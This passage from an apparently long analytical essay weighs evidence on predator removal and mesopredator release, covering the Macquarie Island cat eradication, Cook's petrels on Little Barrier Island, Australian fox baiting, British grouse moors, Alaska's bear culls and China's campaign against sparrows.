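Most later accounts give several causes. The same albatross study lists the loss of the cats, the failing virus, warmer conditions and regrown plants. In 2009 the Australian Antarctic Division had attributed the outbreak to the cat eradication, but its *Macquarie Island albatrosses breed easier after rabbit eradication* also mentions the declining effectiveness of the virus. Springer still gives more weight to the virus and the food supply. The evidence supports the view that removing the cats contributed to the outbreak, probably substantially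 if the virus had made rabbits scarce enough for cats to control, but it does not show that their removal was the main cause.

### Foresight, feasibility and cost

Managers could have foreseen the harm and still been right to risk it, so whether they were to blame is a separate question. Both sides agree that the 1996 cat plan recognised rabbits might increase. Dowding and colleagues emphasise that the plan made rabbit control a goal and part of the campaign against cats. Bergstrom and colleagues find only one sentence in it about an increase in rabbits. They say its main concern was that cats would do more harm to the remaining seabirds if staff went on killing rabbits without also killing cats.

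The parks service later claimed to have foreseen more than that. In January 2009 its spokeswoman, Liz Wren, said that authorities had known from the beginning that removing the cats would increase the rabbits, according to CBS News' *Species Eradication Backfires Big Time*. Researchers had judged the risk worth taking because of the damage to seabirds. Wren said this after the outbreak, so it is weaker evidence of what authorities expected than the plan is. Her statement is also hard to reconcile with the view that cats had little effect on rabbits, which her colleague Springer was defending that year.

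Managers seem to have expected rabbits to increase, but not by as much as they did. When the cat eradication began, managers did not know that the virus would run out, though they had some warning in early 1999, when supplies faltered while they were still hunting the cats. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that if managers had expected a large increase, they might have put much more effort into other controls as soon as they learned that production of the virus would stop.

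Full funding for the rabbit eradication did not come until 2007. Before then, The Independent reported that an A$16.5 million plan was on hold while the federal and state governments argued about who should pay. This delay is easier to criticise than the decision to remove the cats. Whichever control had failed, rabbits were damaging the island and the authorities needed a replacement for the virus.

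Several conservation groups argued that the project should have targeted all the invasive mammals at once. Mick Clout, an invasive species specialist at the University of Auckland, told reporters that it would have been ideal to remove cats and rabbits together, or rabbits first. Removing rabbits first was also risky, because the cats had turned to seabirds when the virus made rabbits scarce. Nobody could yet remove all the species together, so in practice managers could either remove the cats alone or leave them for at least another decade. Bergstrom's team did not argue for leaving them, and in its reply called the eradication "much-needed".

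The original study warned that further conservation work on the island would cost more than A$24 million, and CBS News reported this as the price of repairing the devastation. Dowding and colleagues object that it was not an extra cost. A 1991 management plan had already envisaged eradicating or controlling rabbits, rats and mice once suitable techniques existed. Most of the money was for buying, shipping and spreading bait, which they say would have cost about the same with or without cats, and largely regardless of the number of rabbits.

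They are right that most of the A$24 million was not a cost of removing the cats, but their claim about rabbit numbers is less secure. Terauds and colleagues, including Springer, explain that planners used estimates of the rabbit population to decide how much bait they needed, and that the amount of bait affected how many helicopters and staff and how much fuel were needed. The outbreak may therefore have made the operation more expensive, but neither side in the 2009 exchange estimated by how much.

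## When does removing a predator release smaller predators?

In mesopredator release, removing one predator allows a smaller predator to multiply, often one that eats the same prey. On Macquarie Island, by contrast, a grazer multiplied after the cats were gone.

### How larger predators limit smaller ones

Larger predators kill smaller ones, compete with them for food and frighten them away from good habitat. In one field study that Ritchie and Johnson reviewed, coyotes and red foxes caused 78% of the verified deaths among kit foxes, a small North American species. Other studies in the review found that cheetahs survive alongside lions and hyenas by seeking out areas with few of them, and that red foxes avoid places that lynxes often use. Animals that give up good habitat may eat less and raise fewer young, even if they are never caught.

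Smaller predators can also gain from larger ones. Coyotes scavenge from wolf kills, which lets them hunt less, but they also rest less and wolves sometimes kill them.

The term "mesopredator release" dates from 1988, when Michael Soulé and colleagues tried to explain why birds were disappearing from patches of scrub in Californian suburbs. They suggested that coyotes had been protecting the birds by keeping down cats, foxes and other small predators. Crooks and Soulé (1999), in *Mesopredator release and avifaunal extinctions in a fragmented system*, tested this in 28 patches that housing had cut off from one another.

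Comparing different patches can mislead because small patches lose their coyotes but also have less room for birds and more pet cats nearby. Comparing the same patch at different times is more informative. Coyotes came and went in 13 patches, and visits by smaller predators varied more there than in the other 15. The link with coyotes was statistically significant for cats and skunks but not for opossums or raccoons.

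### Can cats protect birds from rats?

On many islands, cats and rats both eat birds, and cats also eat rats. Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara (1999), in *Cats protecting birds*, modelled this with three linked equations, one for each population. A simplified version of the equation for rats is:

dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K) − eC

The left side is the rate at which the number of rats, R, changes. r is their growth rate, K is the number of rats the food supply can support, C is the number of cats and e is the number of rats each cat eats in a year. Without cats, the last term disappears and the rats increase until they reach K. The increase is large if cats had been holding the rats far below K, and small if the rats were already close to K and short of food.

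Removing the cats protects the birds from cats but exposes them to more rats. Suppose each cat eats *a* birds a year and each rat eats *b*. Removing all C cats saves *a* × C birds a year, while the extra rats eat *b* times the increase in R, the number of rats. The birds are worse off if the second number is larger. In some versions of the model, the birds can survive alongside cats but not alongside rats alone, so removing only the cats drives the birds extinct.

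Russell, Lecomte and colleagues (2009) object in *Intraguild predation and mesopredator release effect on long-lived prey* that this treats all birds as equally valuable to the population. Rats generally take only eggs and chicks, while cats also kill adults. A petrel can breed for decades but lays only one egg at a time, so losing an adult harms the population much more than losing a chick.

They therefore built a model that follows petrels through each stage of life. In it, a cat eats 70 adult petrels, 22 fledglings and 244 rats a year, and a rat eats eight fledglings. Cats drove the petrels extinct within 50 years, with or without rats. Rats alone only made the colony smaller. Eradicating the cats saved the petrels even when the rats then multiplied, and the rats multiplied strongly only if they had plenty of other food. Removing 20% of the cats each year was not enough to save the petrels.

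This is a good reason to remove cats from seabird islands even if the rats have to stay. But it holds only if enough chicks survive the rats to replace the adults that die, and sometimes too few do.

### Cook's petrels on Little Barrier Island

Little Barrier Island (Hauturu) covers about 3,000 hectares off northern New Zealand. Pacific rats had lived there for centuries when cats arrived around 1867. *Costs and benefits for biodiversity following rat and cat eradication* (Griffiths, Bell and colleagues, 2019) reports that the cats wiped out several of the island's bird populations, including the last population of North Island snipe. Between 1977 and 1980, managers eradicated the cats with traps and poison.

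The island has by far the largest colony of Cook's petrel, a small seabird that nests in burrows. In 2007, Matt Rayner of the University of Auckland and colleagues published a study of the bird's breeding success. They monitored chicks from 2004 to 2007 and combined the results with records going back to the early 1970s. According to the NZ Herald, 32% of burrows produced a fledged chick when the island had both cats and rats, 9% when it had only rats, and 59% after managers eradicated the rats in 2004.

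Imber, West and Cooper (2003) reported the earlier records in *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)*. They opened shafts into burrows near the summit and checked which produced chicks. Success averaged 33% over seven seasons between 1971 and 1982, and less than 13% over five seasons between 1984 and 2003. They estimated that in the two most recent seasons, rats ate the eggs or chicks of 70–90% of the pairs that might otherwise have succeeded.

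They also suggest how cats could have protected petrels despite killing large numbers of them. The cats mainly ate petrels in summer and switched to rats in winter, when the petrels were at sea. This could have reduced the rat population just before its annual increase, leaving fewer rats when the petrels returned to breed.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Cat numbers rose between 1971 and 1975, after an earlier eradication attempt had reduced them, yet the petrels' breeding success fell. Imber and colleagues attribute the extra failures to cats killing parents and to a poor season for finding food at sea. The timing after 1980 also doesn't quite fit. Breeding success was still 31% in 1981–82, after the cats were gone, and the first low figure comes from 1984–85. Rats can breed in their first year, so one would expect them to increase sooner. However, the 1981–82 figure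 comes from a single season with 39 burrows, so it is not strong evidence against release.

The recovery after 2004 is the clearest evidence in the case. Griffiths and colleagues report that in the high-altitude habitat where 90% of the petrels breed, breeding success rose from an average of 5% to about 60% in the season after the rats were eradicated. Bird rescue centres on the mainland also received ten times as many recently fledged chicks. The recovery shows that rats were destroying most of the nests, but not that the loss of the cats had made rats more numerous, because removing the rats would have helped the petrels either way. Griffiths and colleagues still describe release as a hypothesis, though it remains the best explanation for the fall in breeding success after 1980.

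### Why altitude mattered

Rats did much less damage at lower elevations. Imber and colleagues found the same pattern on Whenua Hou, an island in the far south of New Zealand, where managers had removed wekas by 1984 and removed Pacific rats in 1998. The table shows the percentage of burrows that produced a chick. The figures for Little Barrier Island with rats were collected after the cats had gone.

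| Site | With Pacific rats | After the rats were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Little Barrier Island, high ground | Under 13% | About 60% |
| Little Barrier Island, low ground | 68% | Little changed |
| Whenua Hou, about 250 metres | 32% | 77% |
| Whenua Hou, 30–100 metres | 66% | 72% |

The 68% comes from only 22 burrows in one season, but the results from Whenua Hou cover many years. Rayner's team thought rats on the lower slopes of Little Barrier Island had a wider range of other food, but Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats* quotes them calling the small effect of rats at low altitude "puzzling".

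Weather seems to have mattered too. While Whenua Hou had rats, breeding success in the higher study area was 7.3% in El Niño years and 52% in other years. After the rats had gone, success stayed high in the El Niño season of 2002–03. Imber and colleagues suspect that El Niño reduced the rats' plant food, so they ate more eggs and chicks. They found no such link on Little Barrier Island. A manager could not have predicted from rat numbers alone how many chicks the rats would eat.

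### Did removing the cats harm the petrels overall?

Breeding success only partly determines the size of a population. The cats mainly killed petrels that had not yet started nesting. In the 1975–76 season, searchers counted 156 cat-killed petrels along 8 kilometres of track. Imber and colleagues scaled this up to the rest of the tracks, allowed for carcasses lying off them, and estimated that cats had killed about 5,000 petrels.

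They compare this with the more than 35,000 eggs and chicks that rats were destroying each year by 2003. The comparison makes the eradication look worse than it was, because rats were already destroying many nests while the cats were there. A fall in breeding success from 33% to 13%, across 50,000 pairs, is a loss of about 10,000 chicks a year. Russell and colleagues assume that 20% of young petrels die in each of the five years before they can breed, so only about a third survive to that age. On that basis, the extra rat predation deprived the colony of about 3,300 future breeders a year, while removing the cats saved up to 5,000 older birds.

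These figures are rough, because cat kills seem to have been near their peak in 1975–76 and the survival rates come from related, larger petrels. But the figures suggest that removing the cats may have done the population little net harm, even though far more nests failed. Imber and colleagues noticed that the colony's slow decline reversed for a time after the eradication, as more young birds survived to breed. They doubted that the reversal could last, because too few chicks were fledging to replace the adults that died.

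Leaving the cats would also have endangered other species. Griffiths and colleagues think cats would probably have eliminated the black petrel from the island. However, skinks seem to have declined between the removal of the cats and the removal of the rats, and nobody has explained why.

The petrels spent 24 years with rats and no cats, partly because removing rats was much more controversial. New Zealand law required consent for dropping rat poison from helicopters, but not for the cat eradication. Some Māori also regarded the Pacific rat, or kiore, as a treasure. According to researchers quoted by the NZ Herald, the conservation department delayed the project for ten years while it tried to resolve the matter with the local iwi (tribe), Ngāti Wai. Before the poisoning, Ngāti Wai moved a couple of hundred of the rats to the mainland.

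### Fox control and cats in Australia

In southern Australia, most programmes to protect wildlife from introduced predators control only foxes. Rees and Hradsky (2024), in *Baiting foxes can make feral cats even more 'brazen'*, explain that foxes scavenge and readily eat poison baits, while cats prefer live prey and are much harder to poison. Managers therefore target the predator that is easier to kill, which may not be the one doing the most harm to a particular native species.

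Rees, Pascoe and colleagues (2023), in *Mesopredator release among invasive predators*, tested how cats respond to fox baiting. In the Glenelg region of Victoria, they compared three pairs of landscapes. In each pair, managers had baited foxes for years in one landscape but not in the other. In the Otway Ranges, they surveyed cats before and after baiting began, with unbaited areas for comparison. Over seven years they set 3,667 cameras, sorted almost 1.5 million images and identified 160 cats by their coat markings.

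The effect of fox baiting on cat density ranged from negligible to a 3.7-fold increase. It tended to be larger where managers had baited for longer and more intensively, as expected if foxes had been suppressing cats. The results were much less certain in the Otways, where baiting had only recently started.

Cats also changed their behaviour. In dry forest, they became more active at night where there were fewer foxes, and in one region they moved around more. Some older studies estimated cat numbers from tracks or sightings, which can increase when cats become bolder. Some apparent releases may therefore have been changes in behaviour, while others may have gone unnoticed because the cats became harder to detect. The team recognised individual cats, so they could estimate density and detectability separately.

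The benefit to native animals was mixed. Long-nosed potoroos, small marsupials related to kangaroos, did much better under long-term fox control, while southern brown bandicoots showed no improvement. Nobody knows how the smaller mammals fared, although they are probably the most vulnerable to cats. In south-western Western Australia, three native species increased after fox control, but seven others declined sharply, including the woylie, another small marsupial. Rees and Hradsky present these declines as a reason to monitor cats more closely, but other causes could have contributed.

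Reptiles near Glenelg also responded in different ways. *Invasive Predator Management Can Mitigate the Impacts of Fire and Low Rainfall* reports that fox baiting was associated with higher capture rates for three species of skink and a lower rate for a fourth. More cats could explain the lower rate, but so could changes among the reptiles themselves, since some of the skinks eat others.

Cats can also increase after fox control because they have more to eat. Stobo-Wilson, Brandle and colleagues (2020), in *Management of invasive mesopredators in the Flinders Ranges, South Australia*, concluded that removing foxes had probably allowed rabbits to increase, and that cats had increased with them. If so, controlling rabbits might reduce cat numbers more effectively than short campaigns against cats.

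Experiments on dingoes, which rank above foxes and cats, give a different result. *Intraguild relationships between sympatric predators exposed to lethal control* compares areas where managers put out poison for dingoes with areas where they did not. Foxes, cats and goannas (large lizards) almost never increased in the poisoned areas, and were usually at least as common in the unpoisoned ones. This is strong evidence that ordinary dingo control does not reliably release smaller predators, but weaker evidence about what would happen if dingoes disappeared altogether, because control may leave enough of them to suppress foxes and cats. The poison may also have killed some of the foxes that would otherwise have benefited.

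### Badgers in Britain and stoats in New Zealand

The British government culled badgers in a randomised trial to find out whether this would reduce tuberculosis in cattle. The trial also gave ecologists a rare chance to study mesopredator release with unculled areas for comparison. In a study included in Ritchie and Johnson's review, the culling was associated with an increase of more than 40% in fox density. Hedgehog density in parks and other grassland that hedgehogs favour rose from 0.9 to 2.4 per hectare over five years of culling. In areas without culling, which had fewer hedgehogs to begin with, it stayed at 0.3 per hectare.

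Evidence from New Zealand is mixed on whether trapping stoats increases rat numbers. The field experiment by Ruscoe and colleagues found no increase in rats after stoat control. Whitau, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of altitude, seedfall and control operations on rat abundance*, analysed rat footprints from tracking tunnels at seven sites in southern beech forests in the north of the South Island, recorded from 1998 to 2016. The tunnels recorded more rats where managers trapped stoats and related predators. They also recorded more rats after heavy falls of beech seed, and fewer at higher altitudes.

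The experiment by Ruscoe and colleagues is better evidence of cause, because Whitau's team relied on trapping that managers did for their own reasons. But 19 years of records may show an effect that a shorter experiment would miss, especially in forests where rat numbers rise and fall with the seed crop. Both findings could be right if stoats limit rats in some forests and food limits them in others. Whitau and colleagues advise managers to consider which predator is the greater threat to local wildlife before trapping stoats without controlling rats.

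### Warming on Marion Island

Small predators can increase after a larger one disappears without the disappearance causing the increase. Marion Island, a South African island in the Southern Ocean, lost its last cats in 1991. House mice have since become more numerous and begun to kill albatross chicks. Release from cats may not explain this, because the cats had eaten mainly petrels. The climate has also become warmer and drier, which favours mice.

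The timing of the mouse increase on Marion fits a changing climate better than the loss of the cats. Mice breed quickly, so if cats had been limiting them, removing the cats should have produced a sharp increase within a few years. The increase has instead been gradual, over decades, as expected from a changing climate, although the loss of the cats may have added to it.

### How strong is the general evidence?

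Ritchie and Johnson found that more than 95% of their 61 studies were consistent with mesopredator release or with larger predators suppressing smaller ones. Only two found no evidence that larger predators control smaller ones. They also report that a change in an apex predator's abundance can have up to a fourfold effect on a mesopredator's abundance.

The 95% figure is good evidence that predators affect one another, but it is not the probability that removing one will make another increase, because it covers several kinds of findings. Some of the studies show only that a smaller predator avoids a larger one. One study found that wild dogs excluded foxes from particular spots but not from the wider landscape. Another found similar numbers of swift foxes in places with different numbers of coyotes, apparently because fox movements made up for the foxes that coyotes killed. Ritchie and Johnson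 count neither of these studies among their two exceptions.

The search for studies probably raised the figure too. "Mesopredator release" was one of the search terms, and researchers who find no release have less reason to use the phrase and may struggle to publish. The studies were concentrated in North America, with wolves, coyotes and foxes heavily represented. Many compared places or periods with different numbers of apex predators, so differences in habitat or food could have produced the same pattern.

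Even where release occurs, its effect may be small compared with that of other factors. In a European study of foxes, wolves and lynxes, foxes increased fastest where the larger predators had declined fastest, but the productivity of the land had about ten times as much effect on fox population growth as the loss of those predators.

### What makes release likely

Release is most likely when the smaller predator has plenty to eat, breeds quickly and has no other large predator to fear. In the Victorian forests that Rees and colleagues studied, people had already removed the dingoes, so foxes were the only larger predator left to limit the cats. Predator control must also be thorough enough to reduce the larger predator for some time, which may be why years of intensive fox baiting had more effect than baiting that had just begun.

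Release is less likely when the smaller predator can avoid or repel the larger one. The two exceptions in Ritchie and Johnson's review were raccoons and skunks living alongside coyotes. Skunks spray attackers, and food may have been so plentiful at the study sites that the animals hardly needed to compete.

Whether release then harms a particular prey species depends on what the smaller predator eats. In Florida, managers killed raccoons to protect sea turtle eggs, but predation on the eggs increased. Ghost crabs also eat the eggs, and they became more numerous because fewer raccoons were eating them.

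Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, has both cats and rats, as Little Barrier Island once did. Managers began eradicating the cats in 2010 and planned to remove the black rats afterwards. Both threaten the red-tailed tropicbird, a seabird that nests on the ground. *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* considers the two threats together, because fewer cats would not help the tropicbirds if the rats then destroyed more nests than the cats had.

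## What happened where land was managed for game or against a crop pest?

The programmes against cats, rats and foxes were mostly meant to protect native wildlife. People also manage land to increase a single species that they hunt, or to reduce one that eats their crops. Such efforts can cover far more land than an island eradication, and one of them probably worsened a famine.

### Deer on the Kaibab Plateau

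The Kaibab Plateau is a forested upland in northern Arizona, beside the Grand Canyon. President Theodore Roosevelt made it part of a game preserve in 1906, and government trappers began killing the predators that ate its mule deer. By 1931 they had killed 4,889 coyotes, 781 mountain lions, 554 bobcats and 20 wolves, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Kapirowitz Plateau*.

In the traditional account, the herd grew from about 4,000 deer in 1906 to 100,000 in 1924 and ran out of food. About 60% of the deer then died over two hard winters, and fewer than 10,000 remained by 1939. Aldo Leopold, an American forester and pioneer of wildlife management, told the story as a warning about killing predators, and ecology textbooks repeated it until the 1970s.

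In 1970 the ecologist Graeme Caughley challenged the figures. As Botzler explains in *Kaibab Plateau deer disaster* (2020), estimates of the 1924 peak ranged from 30,000 to 100,000 deer, and none came from a sound survey. The 60% decline came from one visitor, who estimated that the herd fell from 50,000 to 20,000 between 1924 and 1926. Someone later applied that percentage to the highest estimate of the peak, 100,000. Only the forest supervisor estimated the herd with any regularity. He reported about 30,000 deer in 1923 and a stable herd of about the same size from 1924 to 1929, although most of the herd was said to have died in those years.

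Caughley also doubted that predator control explained the increase. Ranchers kept far fewer sheep, cattle and horses on the plateau by 1931 than in 1889, which left more food for deer. He thought that a change in food or habitat had probably set off the increase, and that the herd stopped growing when the food ran out. As with the cats and the virus on Macquarie Island, two possible causes changed over the same years, so we can't tell from the herd's growth which mattered more.

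The story had almost vanished from teaching when Binkley, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *Bringing back the Kaibab deer story*, argued for restoring it. Deer on the plateau eat mainly aspen in summer, so if the herd had been enormous in the 1920s, few young aspens would have survived that decade. The team dated the plateau's aspens and found about a tenth as many from the 1920s as they would otherwise have expected. Few dated from 1953 to 1962 either, after a second surge in deer. Other things affected aspens too, as unusually many dated from the 1880s and 1890s, when regular ground fires stopped, and from 1968 to 1992, when logging was widespread.

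This evidence doesn't depend on deer counts, and it makes severe overgrazing in the 1920s hard to doubt. It is much weaker evidence of the cause, because hungry deer would have eaten the same aspens whether a lack of mountain lions or a lack of sheep had let them multiply. Binkley and colleagues seem right that all the evidence is consistent with the classic story, but most of it is also consistent with Caughley's explanation.

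### White-tailed deer in eastern forests

The number of white-tailed deer in the eastern United States rose greatly over the second half of the twentieth century, partly because deer were managed for hunters, who benefit from large herds. States limited the shooting of females, which keeps a herd productive, and people in some northern areas fed deer through the winter. Predators were also scarce, some winters were mild, a mixture of farms and forest gave deer plenty to eat, and the number of hunters fell.

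Many studies of deer damage compare a fenced plot with the forest outside it. This shows the effect of having no deer, but not how many deer are too many. *White-tailed deer impact on the vegetation dynamics of a northern hardwood forest* (Horsley, Stout and deCalesta, 2003) describes an experiment in Pennsylvania that controlled the number of deer. At each 65-hectare site, researchers put deer into fenced enclosures of 13 or 26 hectares, at densities from 3.9 to 31.2 per square kilometre. They clear-cut 10% of each enclosure and thinned another 30%, to imitate a forest harvested on a hundred-year cycle. They then recorded the vegetation at intervals for ten years.

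The vegetation changed dramatically above about eight deer per square kilometre. Deer prefer the seedlings of some tree species, so heavy browsing alters which species replace the felled trees and can prevent young trees from growing up at all. Because the researchers set the deer numbers themselves, the experiment is far better evidence of cause than anything from the Kaibab. But the threshold comes from logged forest in one region. Faison (2015), in *Complex effects of ungulate browsers on tree recruitment and herbaceous layers*, points out that ecologists know less about the effects of deer at lower densities or alongside other large plant-eaters.

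Pennsylvania's game commission recommended a maximum of 21 deer per square mile of forest, almost exactly the experiment's threshold. In 2003, the woods around the state's Raystown Lake held an average of 48 per square mile. There, at least, the official limit was reasonable, but the deer density was more than twice as high.

Similar changes have occurred over much larger areas. Tenenbaum (2015), in *Deer account for almost half of long-term forest change, study finds*, reports that a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison linked deer to at least 40% of the changes in plant species in the forests of northern Wisconsin and Michigan over 60 years. Birds, insects and small mammals that depend on the lost plants can also suffer. Even without deer, few young trees under a closed canopy reach full size in any decade, so a forest can look healthy long after its seedlings have stopped surviving.

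### Red grouse on British moors

Red grouse are wild birds that live on heather moorland. In "driven" shooting, beaters frighten the grouse into flying over a line of shooters, so an estate needs a large surplus of birds each autumn. Gamekeepers burn patches of heather to produce fresh shoots for the grouse to eat, and they kill foxes, crows, stoats and weasels. Both practices are legal within limits.

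Other birds that nest on the ground can benefit. *Changes in breeding success and abundance of ground-nesting moorland birds* (Fletcher, Aebischer and colleagues, 2010) reports an eight-year experiment on four areas of moorland in northern England. In one pair of areas, gamekeepers killed predators on the same area throughout and left the other alone. In the second pair, they switched areas after four years, so researchers could compare the same land with and without predator control. Fox numbers fell by 43% and crow numbers by 78%. The table gives the results from *The effects of predator control on breeding moorland birds*, published by the Game & Wildlife Conservation Trust (GWCT), a research charity on the shooting side of the debate.

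| Species | Pairs that fledged young, without control | Pairs that fledged young, with control | Yearly change in numbers, without control | Yearly change in numbers, with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapwing | 19% | 57% | −36% | +66% |
| Golden plover | 18% | 75% | −29% | +36% |
| Curlew | 15% | 51% | −17% | +14% |
| Meadow pipit | 28% | 52% | No effect detected | No effect detected |

These benefits are large, and switching the treatment makes it unlikely that they are due only to better habitat. Breeding alone probably does not explain the growth in lapwings, though. Only 57% of pairs fledged any young, so even if no adults died, each successful pair would have had to add more than two breeding birds a year to produce a 66% increase. Some lapwings probably moved in from elsewhere, in which case the national population gained fewer birds than the moor did.

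Researchers surveyed the same land again in 2018 and 2019, ten years after gamekeepers had stopped killing predators there. According to GWCT's *The role of predation management*, golden plovers had declined by 81%, snipe by 76%, red grouse by 74% and curlews by 24%. Black grouse, which had numbered 69 displaying males in 2003, were gone. Carrion crows had increased by 78% and fox droppings by 127%, though a GWCT (2025) news item swaps these two figures. The amount of heather had not changed, so habitat loss is an unlikely explanation. But gamekeepers had stopped killing predators on all the plots, so there was no comparison area for the later years. Lapwings, curlews and snipe were also declining nationally, and goshawks had increased in a nearby forest.

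Foxes and crows are unusually common in Britain, partly because people long ago wiped out the larger predators, so gamekeepers may be doing work that wolves and lynxes once did. Grouse moors are important to the curlew, a threatened wading bird. The trade magazine Shooting UK cites an estimate that the moors support 36% of the country's breeding curlews.

*The influence of different aspects of grouse moorland management* compares birds on 18 estates, from intensively managed grouse moors to moorland with no shooting. Golden plovers, curlews and snipe were more numerous where gamekeepers controlled predators, but the benefit levelled off at low levels of control. There was much less evidence that burning helped. The comparison is weaker than an experiment because the estates differed in other ways, but it suggests that these waders would do nearly as well with much less intensive management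 than driven grouse shoots use.

The clearest harm is to birds of prey. Hen harriers eat grouse, and some people kill them despite their legal protection. *Patterns of satellite tagged hen harrier disappearances suggest widespread illegal killing* (Murgatroyd, Redpath and colleagues, 2019) reports on 58 young harriers fitted with satellite tags. Investigators confirmed four illegal killings, and another 38 birds vanished when their tags stopped suddenly without signs of a fault. Harriers were ten times as likely to die or disappear in areas where grouse moor covered half the land as in areas with none. Only 17% survived their first year, compared with about 37% of males and 54% of females on Orkney, which has no managed grouse moors.

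Most of this evidence is circumstantial because there is no body to examine when a bird vanishes. But when harriers died naturally, searchers could usually expect to find the tag. Tags of the same type rarely failed in a study of a related species, and failures would not cluster on grouse moors. Illegal killing is therefore by far the most likely explanation for the disappearances.

Ewing, Thomas and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Illegal killing associated with gamebird management*, using data from 148 harriers tracked between 2014 and 2021. They attributed 27–43% of deaths in the first year of life, and 75% of deaths between the ages of one and two, to illegal killing. In *Hen Harrier Survival*, written for moor owners, the Moorland Association complains that headlines made it sound as though three-quarters of all hen harriers were being killed. The correction is fair,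 because the 75% is a share of the deaths in one age group, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that illegal killing is common.

Harriers can benefit from the predator control used in grouse management, because they nest on the ground, where foxes can take their chicks. Countryfile's *Birds of prey benefit from moorland management, finds study* describes a ten-year project at Langholm Moor in south-west Scotland, where harriers, curlews, golden plovers and snipe all did better under legal predator control. The bird conservation charity RSPB acknowledges in *Hen Harriers on the rise but illegal persecution continues* that the species is increasing, but thinks illegal killing still holds it back.

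The effect of burning on peat is more disputed. Peat forms from dead plants in waterlogged ground and stores a lot of carbon. The British government considers 80% of England's peatlands degraded and regards regular burning as one cause in the uplands. Since 30 September 2025, land managers in England have needed a licence to burn vegetation on peat deeper than 30 centimetres in "less favoured areas", a category of poor, mostly upland farmland. The previous rules applied only to certain protected sites with peat deeper than 40 centimetres.

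The NFU, a farmers' union, says in *Heather and grass burning in England* (2025) that the new rules cover 676,628 hectares and are unjustified. In *Changes to the heather and grass burning regulations*, written for GWCT, Appleton (2025) puts this at more than three times the area previously covered and criticises gaps in the evidence behind the change. The government's conservation adviser supports the change. In *Natural England's response to Defra's consultation on heather and grass burning*, Holmes (2025) expects the law to help restore and rewet peatland. The campaign site Raptor Persecution UK reports in *More excellent news* (2025) that in January 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge by the Moorland Association, which represents moor owners, and that the association appealed in February.

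Scotland passed a stricter law in 2024. According to NatureScot's *Muirburn licensing*, land managers can get a licence to burn on peatland, which the law defines as peat at least 40 centimetres deep, for purposes such as restoring nature or preventing wildfires, but not to improve the ground for grouse. The licences were due to start in January 2026, but ministers postponed them until autumn 2026 after severe wildfires, according to the Scottish Government's *Muirburn licence scheme*. Wildfire risk complicates limits on burning, because controlled burning removes vegetation that could fuel a larger and deeper fire.

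### Bears, wolves and caribou in Alaska

Alaska's intensive management law directs the state to produce plenty of moose and caribou for people to eat. The state's Board of Game sets goals for herds and harvests, and the state can pursue them by killing predators. The most disputed programme concerns the Mulchatna caribou herd in the south-west. The herd peaked at around 190,000 animals and once supplied dozens of communities with up to about 4,770 caribou a year (Bohrer 2026, *Alaska Agents Can Kill Bears From Helicopters To Protect Caribou*). By 2025 it had fallen to about 13,000 (The Wildlife Society, *Alaska predator control deemed unconstitutional*).

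Alaska first killed wolves to help the caribou herd, then added bears to the cull in 2022. KTOO's *After legal challenge, Alaska judge approves state's revised bear cull* (2026) explains that staff aim to kill the bears in May, when caribou are calving, before the bears can take the calves. Staff can shoot the bears from helicopters. Conservation groups say the state has killed nearly 200 bears since 2023, including dozens of cubs.

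The Alaska Department of Fish and Game considers the programme a success because more calves survived and the herd grew. Removing bears could have caused this if they had been limiting the herd, but so could changes in weather, food or disease. To separate these causes, the department would need to compare the herd with a similar one whose predators it left alone.

Wildlife managers in Idaho made such a comparison, but with mule deer and different predators. In a six-year study, they killed more predators than usual in four areas and the usual number in four others. Idaho Fish and Game's *Mule deer study increased predator harvest effects mixed* reports that removing nearly 1,700 coyotes and 150 mountain lions improved the survival of fawns and adults, but that the population gained relatively little. Better calf survival in Alaska is therefore encouraging for the state, but it does not prove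 that killing bears will restore the herd.

Courts have stopped the bear killing twice and allowed it twice. In early 2025, Judge Andrew Guidi ruled the programme unconstitutional. The board had not given the public proper notice and, according to Missoula Current, had not considered data on the bear population. On 27 March, the board reinstated the programme as an emergency regulation. On 7 May, a judge declined to block it, citing a lack of jurisdiction. In *State Moves Forward with Bear Removal Program to Support Mulchatna Caribou Herd* (2025), the Alaska Department of Law treated that order as permission to proceed, and staff killed 11 brown bears in one weekend. A court then struck down the emergency regulation as a "bad faith attempt to circumvent" the earlier ruling.

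The board later approved a revised programme, and two conservation groups sued again. On 6 May 2026, Judge Adolf Zeman refused to suspend it while the case continued, because the groups had not shown that the state lacked a reasonable basis for its plan. He did not decide whether the programme is legal. The ruling lets the state kill an unlimited number of black and brown bears across about 40,000 square miles, according to *Court Ruling Lets State Kill Bears in Southwest Alaska Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* (2026) from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that sued. World Animal News reported in *Aerial Bear Killings Resume In Alaska As Conservation Groups Continue Legal Fight* (2026) that the killing had resumed by early June.

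### China's war on sparrows

In 1958 China began a campaign to eliminate four pests: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. The first three spread disease, and sparrows were included because farmers complained that they ate grain. People smashed nests and eggs, shot the birds with slingshots, and banged pots and pans to keep them in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. Within two years sparrows had almost disappeared from China. The official count was about two billion killed, but VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) notes that researchers distrust this figure because local officials had political reasons to exaggerate.

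Sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70–80% of the food they bring their chicks. Accounts from the time describe insect outbreaks across the countryside in 1959 and city trees stripped of their leaves. China was then entering the worst famine in recorded history, which killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people between 1959 and 1961. Historians had long suspected that the loss of the sparrows contributed to it, but nobody had measured how much.

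Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, attempted this by comparing counties. Nobody had counted sparrows before the campaign, so the team used modern bird sightings and data on climate, soil and elevation to estimate how well each county suited sparrows. Counties that suited them better should have had more sparrows to lose. For harvests, the team used local histories that county committees compiled decades later, after the pressure to inflate the figures had gone. The sample included 421 counties that grew rice and 495 that grew wheat, many of which grew both.

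Their method, called difference-in-differences, can be written in simplified form as:

Y(c, t) = β(t) × S(c) + county effect + year effect + error

Y is the harvest in county c in year t, and S is how well the county suits sparrows. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as soil, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country at once. β(t) is the extra gain or loss in harvest in sparrow-friendly counties compared with 1957. If the method works, β should be close to zero before the campaign and negative after it.

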